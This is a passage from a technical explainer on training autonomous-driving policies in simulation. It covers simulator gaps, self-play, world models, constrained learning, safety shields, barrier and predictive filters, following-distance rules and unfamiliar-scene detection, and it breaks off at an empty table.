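They also warn against rewarding habits instead of results. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded habits such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over for a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. That can remove faults that appear during development but gives little assurance about situations the researchers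 didn't try.

### What the simulator leaves out

Even with a well-chosen reward, a policy learns only to drive in its simulator. Gigaflow's policy has never driven a real car, and its developers say they would need techniques for transferring it to the physical world before making any claims about its performance there. Simulators differ from real roads in what the car can observe, how it moves, and how other people behave.

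In a fast simulator, the policy receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds instead of camera images. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any onboard sensors could supply such a list. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits the number of objects, but it doesn't explicitly model objects blocking each other from view. A child standing behind a parked van may still be on the list, so training does little to teach the policy to slow down beside vans. The Tartu team had the same problem, and says its policies will need training with hidden objects and detection errors before they can work in traffic.

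Realistic pictures would help, but they take much longer to compute, and self-play needs billions of steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a compromise, a simulator called *Pictura* that is fast enough for self-play and gives the policy a view from the driver's position, with lanes and vehicles drawn as plain shapes. Policies trained this way can learn that a van blocks the view, but they can't learn what glare or a dirty lens does to a picture.

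Vehicle physics can go wrong in less obvious ways. In the early Tartu experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because nothing in the simulator made them slide. The researchers added a friction coefficient $\mu$, chosen at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $r$ is

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². For a bend with a radius of 20 metres, this gives 42 km/h at the low end of the range and 57 km/h at the high end. On ice, with a coefficient of about 0.1, the limit is about 16 km/h, and the policy never practised in such conditions.

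The researchers also made each vehicle steer and accelerate up to 10% more or less strongly than the policy commanded, without including this change in the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the controls respond in a more complicated way. That failure came from moving between two simulators, and a real car with worn tyres and four passengers may differ even more from the simulated vehicles used in training.

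Simulators also have bugs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that once their policy was very good, extremely rare programming errors in the simulator accounted for most of the remaining crashes and departures from the road. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because they crossed a gap less than a millimetre wide that existed only in the map file. The developers had to watch recordings of the incidents to tell which were caused by the policy and which by bugs. Fixing the bugs also improved the policy's driving in the outside tests.

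### Other drivers are not copies

Self-play has had its greatest successes in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A chess program that plays well against itself will usually beat people too, even if its moves look strange. Drivers mostly want to avoid each other, and they rely on shared habits to do so. Two copies of a policy trained by self-play may learn that the car on the left always goes first at a narrow gap. The rule works until one of them meets a human driver who doesn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

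Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured the problem with a benchmark released in May 2026. They trained planners by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them in 1,000 difficult scenes, such as merges and blocked lanes. A planner with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars controlled by a standard traffic model, in which each car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the one in front. The collision rate with the standard model did not fall steadily as training continued, so more self-play would probably not have solved the problem.

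The planner's overall score also fell, from 60 out of 100 among copies of itself to 47 in the standard traffic and 39 among replayed human drivers. Some of the last drop may have occurred because replayed drivers can't brake or swerve to avoid the planner's car. The planner still scored higher in these difficult scenes than the other basic planners in the comparison, including one trained to imitate people. In ordinary scenes, a cautious rule-based planner usually did better. The best results generally came from combining the two, with the rule-based planner driving until all of its candidate plans would crash, leave the road or make no progress.

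These results don't show that all self-play has this weakness. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow with narrowing the gap by giving its copies such varied rewards, though the training took ten days on an enormous scale. But they argue that nuPlan, one of the tests on which Gigaflow set a record, is too easy to settle the question, because simple lane-following with a collision check does almost as well there.

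A little human driving may be a cheaper remedy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small policy $\tau$ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the imitation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

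Training reduces the total $\mathcal{L}$. The KL penalty works much like the one in Huawei's training objective, applied in the situations the new policy gets into. There are many ways to drive without crashing, and the imitation only pulls the new policy towards one that people would recognise, so it doesn't need to drive well itself.

In 10,000 scenes with replayed human traffic, the share in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. But the share in which it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the overall score hardly changed. Ten minutes of human driving gave a worse overall score than none, and 30 hours gave only a slightly better one than 30 minutes. The result is useful mainly because it suggests that a policy can learn some human habits from very little data. It doesn't suggest that the policy is ready for the road, since with scenes of about nine seconds, a 0.7%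 rate means the car causes about one collision in every 20 minutes of simulated driving.

Imitation may also be less helpful in an emergency. *TerraZero* criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the policy to recorded behaviour, when self-play is meant to explore beyond it. If hardly any drivers in the recordings had to avoid a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, a policy that imitates them will have learned little about how to do so.

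### Generated worlds

Rare scenes are also where generated worlds could help most. A driving world model is a neural network that takes recent sensor readings and the car's next action and generates the readings that should follow. Repeating this many times a second produces a world in which a policy can drive. The older method rebuilds a scene from a recording, and its images tend to become less accurate when the simulated car goes somewhere the recording car didn't. A world model can fill in the missing street and add things that were never there.

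In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Waymo says the model generates both camera images and lidar readings (distances measured by laser), and that engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Its examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. In simulated training, the model could give Waymo's driving policy practice with events that its cars have seldom or never recorded. It also reduces the sensor gap, because the policy has to detect objects in the generated sensor data.

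A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. Suppose the model draws a fire hose across a street, but the hose flattens when the car drives over it and the firefighters carry on working. The policy would learn that driving over hoses is harmless. Engineers can check common scenes against real recordings, but they have almost no recordings of rare events such as an elephant on the road. A world model is therefore hardest to check in rare scenes, where it is most valuable.

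There is no agreed way to measure realism even for ordinary traffic. One public test, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, compares the movements of simulated road users with recorded ones. On its 2023 scale, the recordings themselves scored 72 out of 100 and Gigaflow's policy scored 62. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried a policy under which nobody moved, and it scored 50. Adding small random errors to the positions of their road users also gained them two points without improving the driving, because the recordings contain sensor noise.

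A model that drives realistically doesn't necessarily drive well. On the 2024 version of the realism test, Distelzweig and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate people scored 74, while their self-play planner scored 64. When both drove through the difficult scenes in standard traffic, the imitator scored 28 and the self-play planner 47.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries, says that its simulator is 99.7% realistic. That number means little unless we know what Waabi compared and in which situations. An average can hide the cases that matter here. For example, a simulator that reproduced 997 ordinary drives perfectly and got three emergencies completely wrong could also score 99.7%.

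## How can a learning driver be kept from dangerous actions?

A policy trained in simulation can still learn dangerous behavior, so developers also want to limit what it does while it learns and once it drives. Constrained learning adjusts the policy during training until the average harm it causes is within a set limit. A safety filter is separate software that checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. A filter can prevent even the first crash, but it needs a model that predicts the results of each action, which is hard to build for a street.

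### A limit on average harm

Many published reward functions for driving have collision penalties that are far too small. In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit on collisions instead of choosing the penalty, and the training procedure searches for a penalty that keeps collisions within that limit.

The mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the policy $\pi$ receives a reward and may also incur a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward for a trip and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, the problem is

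$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit. A common way to solve it combines the two totals using a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ acts as the collision penalty. The procedure improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures how often the policy now crashes, and then updates the penalty:

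$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the policy crashes too often and falls once its crash rate is within the limit.

Because the limit applies to an average, it permits individual crashes. If $d$ is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to constrained learning for this reason. It argues that rare catastrophic failures are unacceptable in a system such as a car, and it requires the probability of failure to be zero.

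Setting $d$ to zero would not be enough, because the procedure raises the penalty only after crashes occur. Suppose that reckless driving crashes on 30% of trips, and that careful driving never crashes but earns 1.5 fewer points per trip. Careful driving scores higher once $0.3\lambda$ exceeds 1.5, so $\lambda$ must exceed 5. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 1 and the limit is 0.01, each round of training adds 0.29 to the penalty, which takes 18 rounds to pass 5. With 100 trips in a round, the car would crash about 540 times before careful driving scored higher. A larger starting penalty would shorten this phase, but the designer would again have to guess the penalty.

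These methods often work well in practice but can't guarantee safety at any particular time (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They are therefore reasonable for simulated training.

Even there, the results so far are weak. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested five constrained-learning algorithms on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and scenes from nuPlan. They trained on 5,000 scenes from each dataset and tested on 1,000 others, in a simulator where the surrounding traffic could react. Collisions and driving off the road each carried a 2-point penalty.

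They then trained a second network to predict how many steps remained before the next collision or departure from the road, and gave this prediction to each policy along with its usual inputs. A policy that receives a warning two seconds before danger should have more information to use than one that learns only from the crash itself. The table gives the average cost per scene, where lower is better.

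| Algorithm | Waymo, no forecast | Waymo, forecast | nuPlan, no forecast | nuPlan, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The forecast reduced the cost for four of the five algorithms on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it reduced the cost for three and more than doubled it for the other two. With the forecast, TRPO-PID reached its destination in 71% of nuPlan scenes instead of 52%, but its cost also rose.

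The recorded human drivers had an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan. Even the best of the trained policies had an average cost about 7 times as high on Waymo and 16 times as high on nuPlan. Every trained policy left the road in at least 8% of scenes. A forecast can help a policy learn caution, but it doesn't constrain the policy's actions.

### A shield worked out in advance

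A safety filter blocks a learning driver's dangerous actions before the car carries them out. One kind, usually called a shield, starts from a simplified model of the road. The designer lists every situation that can occur in the model and marks the collisions. A computer then works backwards, marking each situation in which no action is sure to keep the car out of the marked ones, until it finds no more. For each remaining situation, the shield stores the actions that keep the car out of the marked ones. On the road, it only has to look up the current situation and check whether the proposed action is on the list.

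In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built such shields for the CARLA driving simulator. In one test, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in 2-metre steps up to 100 metres, and its speed in whole metres per second up to 20, giving about 1.1 million combinations (51 × 51 × 21 × 21). Every half second each car could accelerate, brake or coast, and the shield had to prevent a collision whatever the other car did.

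The thesis also dealt with delayed sensor data. If the car's sensors take a second to report another vehicle's position, the shield has to allow for everything that vehicle could have done in the meantime. Cano Córdoba computed shields for delays of up to 1.5 seconds and made CARLA's standard driver more reckless so that the shields would have something to correct. They prevented every collision from a range of starting positions and speeds. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier because they had to allow for the worst-case position of the other car. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with the longest delay.

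In a second test, with pedestrians at a crossing, the model assumed that a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction every half second, so after a delay of 1.5 seconds a pedestrian might be 3 metres from the last reported position. The shields again prevented every violation, although the car occasionally entered a situation for which the shield had no safe action. Cano Córdoba attributes this to rounding errors in the model and suggests a finer grid. But halving the steps for all four quantities would multiply the 1.1 million combinations by about 16, and this model contains only two cars.

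A shield that prepares for every possible movement can also stop the car from moving at all. In a car park, a pedestrian two metres away could always step in front of the bumper. For automated parking, Cano Córdoba therefore designed a shield that uses probabilities. It allows action $a$ in situation $s$ if

$$P(s,a) \ge q\,P^*(s),$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the highest achievable chance of avoiding a collision over the next few steps after taking $a$, $P^*(s)$ is the chance with the best available action, and $q$ is a number below 1. With $q$ at 0.95, if the best action has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield allows anything above about 94%. If the best chance is only 60%, it allows anything above 57%. There is always something for the car to do, but the rule doesn't put a fixed ceiling on the risk.

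The model of the car came from experiments on a detailed simulation of a real vehicle. The model of pedestrians was cruder: they moved at random, and their direction at one step did not affect their direction at the next. Children moved more erratically than adults, and older people less. To keep the calculation small, each nearby pedestrian had a separate shield, and the car could take only actions that all the shields allowed. In principle, one shield could require braking while another required accelerating. The thesis does not define what the car would do then, but this never happened in the experiments.

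### The smallest correction

A shield of this kind can require a sudden change from full acceleration to full braking. A control barrier function is a way to make the correction gradual. The designer chooses a function $B(x)$ that is positive when state $x$ is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then allows only actions $u$ for which

$$\dot B(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

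where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the edge, $B$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the policy proposes an action $u_\pi$ that breaks the rule, the filter finds the closest action that obeys it:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\,(u-u_\pi)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x).$$

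For example, suppose a designer wants a car to stay at least two seconds behind the one in front. If $D$ is the gap in metres, $v$ is the car's speed and $v_f$ is the front car's speed, then $B = D - 2v$. When the car accelerates at $u$ and the front car holds its speed, $B$ changes at the rate $v_f - v - 2u$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the gap is 42 metres and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then $B$ is 2, and the rule requires $-2u \ge -1$, so the car may accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s². If the policy proposes 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.5. With a gap of 50 metres, the limit would be 2.5 m/s² and the filter would leave the proposal unchanged.

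If the vehicle 42 metres ahead is standing still, the rule requires braking at 9.5 m/s², more than most cars can manage. The optimisation then has no solution, even though a car braking at 8 m/s² could stop in 25 metres. This $B$ is therefore not a valid barrier function for a car with ordinary brakes, because a valid one must leave a feasible action at every point in the safe region. Finding a valid function is fairly easy for a single lane but much harder for a busy junction.

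### Keeping a way out

A predictive filter avoids the need for such a function by simulating each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. It approves the action only if the fallback would still work. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 12 metres ahead, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which would stop it in 10 metres. The policy proposes keeping the same speed for a tenth of a second. That would leave 11 metres, so the filter allows it. A second such step would leave 10 metres, which is just enough, so the filter allows that too. A third would leave only 9, so the filter rejects it and the car brakes, even if the policy has not detected the obstacle at all.

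The approach works only if the fallback is safe. A stopped car stays safe in an empty car park, but on a motorway the simulation also has to include the traffic behind.

### A safe following distance

To use any of these filters in traffic, a designer has to decide how badly other drivers might behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is the best-known set of rules for this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe gap is

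$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\,\right]_+ .$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to start braking, and might accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{front}}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

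The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² before braking. Suppose also that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.4 metres before braking, by which time it could reach 21.5 m/s, and another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds at 20 m/s.

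A filter can apply this rule to every proposed action. Suppose the gap is 44 metres and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. This would bring the car to 20.2 m/s, and the minimum gap at that speed is 44.3 metres, so the filter rejects the action. It would allow the car to keep its current speed. If another car cuts in 25 metres ahead, the gap is too small through no fault of the rear car, but the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. The difference between the actual gap and $d_{\min}$ can also serve as the function $B$ in a barrier filter, because it accounts for the distances the cars need to stop.

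The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations on the example show.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |

An optimistic assumption can lead to a serious crash. Suppose the designer assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², so the filter accepts a gap of 35 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds in the worst way the rule allows, the rear car will hit it at about 29 km/h. On a dry road, though, the rear car would probably brake harder than 4 m/s² in an emergency.

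A pessimistic assumption causes different problems because it makes the car leave a larger gap. At 20 m/s, with cars 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps, compared with about 2,500 with 24-metre gaps. Human drivers would also keep moving into the larger gap, and the car would have to brake each time. The formula is valuable because it makes these choices explicit, but it can't predict how hard the next driver will brake.

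### Does a filter stop the policy from learning?

Oh and colleagues proved that frequent overrides by a filter need not prevent a policy from learning to drive well in the long run. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces an action only when it would lead to a state where some later failure might become unavoidable. The best policy that never fails proposes only safe actions, so a perfect filter never changes them, and that policy remains available during training. The filtered actions are safe whatever the learner proposes. A standard learning algorithm that treats the filter as part of the environment can therefore approach the performance of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

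They tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, using a small wheeled robot called Car. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In another, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

One filter simulated a fallback that brought the robot to a stop. With this filter, the robot never hit a pillar or crossed the wall in either task. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether each situation was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either a constrained-learning algorithm or ordinary reinforcement learning that ended an attempt after a violation. The final policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained with those two methods. On the circle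 task, the stopping filter also made learning faster, probably because the robot wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

These are good results, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The pillars and the wall didn't move, so the robot was certain to be safe once it stopped. The researchers had also already trained the fallback manoeuvre by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the count of zero covers only the later training. They point out that exact methods for computing a perfect filter become impractical beyond about six continuous quantities, while the robot's observations contained more than 40. A car at a junction must track the position, direction and speed of every nearby road user.

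### A filter needs a model, and a model needs exploration

All of these filters predict the results of an action. Good predictions require experience of similar actions, which a filter may block because their results are uncertain. Suppose a filter blocks hard swerves on wet roads because it has no reliable data on them. The car then never collects the data that would show which swerves are safe, so the filter could block them indefinitely, even when a swerve is the only way to avoid hitting a child.

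Yang and colleagues formalise this circle using a "feasible zone", the set of situations and actions known to be safe. A larger zone lets the learner collect more data, which makes the model more accurate, and a more accurate model enlarges the zone. Their method starts with a small zone and repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model improves. The car would never leave the known zone while learning.

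To enlarge the zone, the learner has to draw conclusions about actions it hasn't taken. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires an assumption about how the world behaves outside the zone, and the usual assumption is smoothness:

$$\text{distance between results} \le L \times \text{distance between situations and actions}.$$

If steering by 5 degrees moved the car a certain distance, steering by 6 degrees can't move it much further. The filter uses a number, $L$, as the limit on how much further. If the designer sets $L$ too low, the filter may allow dangerous actions. If $L$ is too high, the filter can rule out very few bad outcomes, so the zone stops growing.

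One of their tests used a simulated object moving along a line, with a controller that could push it either way. The method found the whole of the largest possible safe zone when a small region around the resting point was known exactly, but only 0.04% of it when just the resting point was known. The choice of $L$ mattered just as much. The true value was 1.73. With $L$ set to 1.90, the method still found the whole zone, but at 2.00, an overestimate of only 16%, it found 1.08%, which would have made the filter almost useless. On a harder task, with a pendulum, it found about half of the zone even with the standard settings.

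Roads are often not smooth in this sense. A car can cross from dry asphalt onto ice within a metre, and the same steering then has a very different result. A value of $L$ large enough to allow for ice everywhere would stop the zone from growing, while a smaller one would be wrong wherever there is ice. Widening a known region therefore seems most promising for the car's own mechanics on a surface that engineers have measured, and less so for the behaviour of other people.

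Another option is to learn the model in simulation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did this for three small tasks, including a simplified Pac-Man game. They tried each action in each situation between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator to estimate a range for the probability of each result. The shield then assumed the worst values within those ranges.

With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level, and when a shield did meet it, it was very cautious. More samples narrowed the ranges and improved the reward. Shields that used the observed frequencies instead of ranges often earned more reward at first but frequently missed the safety requirement.

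Collecting enough samples would be a serious problem on a road. To show with 95% confidence that an action in one situation causes a collision less than once in a million times, a developer would need about three million attempts without a collision. A simulator could run them, but they would establish the collision rate in the simulator, not on real roads. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also note that samples alone can't prove that an unobserved result is impossible, so they have to know the possible results in advance or assume a minimum probability for each. For street driving, somebody must therefore have already included hazards such as a fire hose or a loose horse in the model.

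In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) have the shield learn alongside the policy. The shield starts with the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. It estimates the probabilities from what happens during training and updates its list of permitted actions every 1,000 episodes. Suppose the estimated chance that an action leads to an accident is between 10% and 30%, and the highest chance allowed is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it.

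The cautious version could not distinguish actions known to be dangerous from those it had little data on, so it blocked both, and the data never improved. The researchers therefore made 5% of actions random and let these bypass the shield, which helped the learner find much better routes in two of the five tasks. At that rate, a car making ten decisions a second would take an unchecked random action every two seconds on average. Accepting this danger in order to learn may be reasonable in a simulator, but not when driving beside a cyclist.

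The experiments, each repeated 100 times, also showed that a shield can fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In one task, the learner chose between two roads of 100 steps, and the designers had put a delayed risk on the more rewarding one. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead allowed that road, and 40.1% of runs ended in an unsafe state. No runs did when the shield looked 100 steps ahead, because it blocked the road. In an aircraft task, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe run, above the shield's 5% limit. By then the shield could rarely find an action that met the limit, so it mostly allowed the least dangerous ones available.

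### What the sensors miss, and the cost of caution

Even a filter with an excellent model can only check an action against sensor readings, which may be wrong. Small errors are manageable if the designer knows how large they can be. In the following-distance example, suppose the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18 m/s. The true minimum gap is then 48 metres instead of 43, so a designer who expects errors of this size can add 5 metres to the required gap.

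If the sensors miss the other vehicle entirely, the filter will calculate that the road is clear and approve the action, however large the safety margin. A false detection can also be dangerous, because the car may brake hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated distance readings and found that policies with the forecast performed better than those without it. But random noise is a fairly mild test, since a real detector may repeatedly miss the same kind of object.

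Late or uncertain information also makes a filter more cautious. Cano Córdoba measured the effect of delay in a simple grid game, where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it and a shield prevented collisions. Without delay, the robot collected about 50 treasures in 2,000 steps and the shield intervened 117 times. With a three-step delay, the robot collected 30 and the shield intervened 182 times.

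Brorholt and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a task where the learner collected rewards near a hazard. As the shield looked further ahead, the policy became safer but achieved less.

| Steps the shield looked ahead | Unsafe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

For a taxi, a low reward might mean waiting at a junction until the road is empty in both directions. Caution can also create danger if impatient drivers overtake the waiting taxi or a needless stop surprises the car behind. Cano Córdoba adds that passengers may lose trust in a car that seems too cautious, and doubts whether shields that prepare for every possible movement are viable. Probabilistic shields relax this requirement, but somebody then has to decide how much risk to accept. Constrained learning requires the same decision, but a shield applies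 the limit to each action and can do so from the start.

### Waymo's onboard check

Waymo uses something similar to these filters in its commercial cars. According to the company's December 2025 description of its technology, the driving software generates a path and a separate validation layer in the car checks it. Waymo's cars don't explore at random on the street, so the layer is probably most useful for catching bad paths that the software still generates after training, for example in a scene that its training didn't cover.

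The company's description doesn't specify the rules the layer applies or how hard it assumes other drivers might brake, and it gives no figures on how often the layer rejects a path. The layer might resemble a predictive filter, a following-distance rule or neither. If it doesn't detect objects independently, it could share the driving software's blind spots, as Waymo's Critic might.

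## What does the car do when it meets something unfamiliar?

A driverless car in an unfamiliar scene can slow down, try to learn more, ask a person for help, or stop. All of these depend on the software detecting that something is unusual, which it may fail to do. Each response can also go wrong. In 2026 a Waymo taxi in Austin drove past a school bus that was loading students after a remote worker gave the taxi a wrong answer, and in 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along the street while pulling over.

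### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A network's own confidence is a poor guide. A typical classifier gives each category of object a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network's categories are cyclist, pedestrian and car, and it gives a loose horse scores of 6, 2 and 1. When it converts these scores into probabilities, the horse is a cyclist with 98% probability. But the probabilities must add up to 1 across the categories the network has, so the 98% only means that the horse looks much more like a cyclist than like a pedestrian or a car. The software that plans the car's path may then treat the horse as a cyclist. *SUPER-AD* (2025) points out that planners trained together with their vision systems have no way to recognise that their input is uncertain. It proposes estimating the uncertainty for each small patch of road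 and passing that estimate to the planner.

Another remedy is to train several networks for the same job from different random starting values and compare their outputs. Training pushes them towards the same output in common scenes, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. On an empty street, five planned paths might end within 20 centimetres of each other. In front of a fire hose, two might go straight over it, two might stop and one might go round. Such disagreement is a warning, but it can fail to appear because networks trained on the same data may share blind spots, as Waymo's Driver and Critic might.

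*Mimir* (2025) notes that using several models together can detect unfamiliar conditions but makes deployment significantly more demanding, since developers have to train them all and the car's computer has to run them. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that produces a range of possible paths and uses their spread to estimate its uncertainty. In the CARLA simulator, a simple rule based on this estimate raised the driving score by only 1.7%.

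Out-of-distribution detection looks for signs that a scene differs from the training data. One version watches the car's predictions about other road users. If $\epsilon_t$ is the latest prediction error, $f$ describes how likely each error is in familiar traffic, and $g$ does the same for unfamiliar traffic, the detector keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\ W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right).$$

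It raises an alarm when the total $W_t$ passes a threshold. One bad prediction may be chance, but a run of them pushes the total up. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this approach with separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic. The method needs far less computation than a group of networks, but the predictions usually have to be wrong several times before the alarm sounds.

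Other detectors check whether the network's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes, look unusual. This measures novelty rather than the chance of failure. A pink lorry may be new to the network but easy to avoid, and a common kind of junction may regularly cause errors.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared novelty monitors with monitors trained on past failures, using a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a failure when the network misplaced the lanes by more than half a metre on average. Each monitor's score was the chance that it rated a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best novelty monitor scored 0.73. A monitor trained on past failures scored 0.78 using internal features, and one that used only the finished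 lane map scored 0.83.

The same pattern appeared with a network that plans the car's path, where a failure meant an average error of more than 2 metres. A monitor using internal features scored 0.87. One that used only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path scored 0.92, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. A developer may therefore be able to build a good monitor without looking inside the network. But even after the best lane monitor discarded the riskiest 40% of camera frames, about 23% of the remaining frames contained failures.

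When dangerous scenes are rare, the alarm is harder to use because most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 scenes in 100,000 are dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 9 of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop too often to work as a taxi.

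### Waiting, creeping or going

Slowing down is usually a sensible first response because the car can still choose another action afterwards. It also gives the sensors more time, shortens the stopping distance, and makes a collision less damaging. However, a slow car is a hazard on a motorway.

After slowing down, the car has to choose what to do without knowing everything that matters. In planning under uncertainty, the software assigns a probability to each thing that might be true, such as a vehicle approaching behind a parked van, and updates it as new sensor readings arrive. It compares plans by how well they would turn out on average across the possibilities. A plan can also be useful because of what it reveals. Creeping forward until the sensors can see past the van takes a few seconds, but it lets the car choose with much better information.

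Suppose a car waits at a junction where a van blocks its view of the crossing road. Each outcome below is scored in seconds of delay, and a collision counts as 100,000 seconds. The numbers are invented for illustration.

- If the car waits, the van leaves after 60 seconds and the view is clear.
- Creeping forward takes 5 seconds. If a vehicle is coming, there is a 1% chance that it hits the car's nose, and otherwise the car waits another 5 seconds for it to pass.
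- Going immediately costs no time, but if a vehicle is coming, there is a 10% chance of a collision.

With a 2% chance that a vehicle is coming, the expected penalty for going is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 200 seconds. For creeping, it is 5 + 0.02 × (0.01 × 100,000 + 5), or about 25 seconds.

| Chance that a vehicle is coming | Wait | Creep | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
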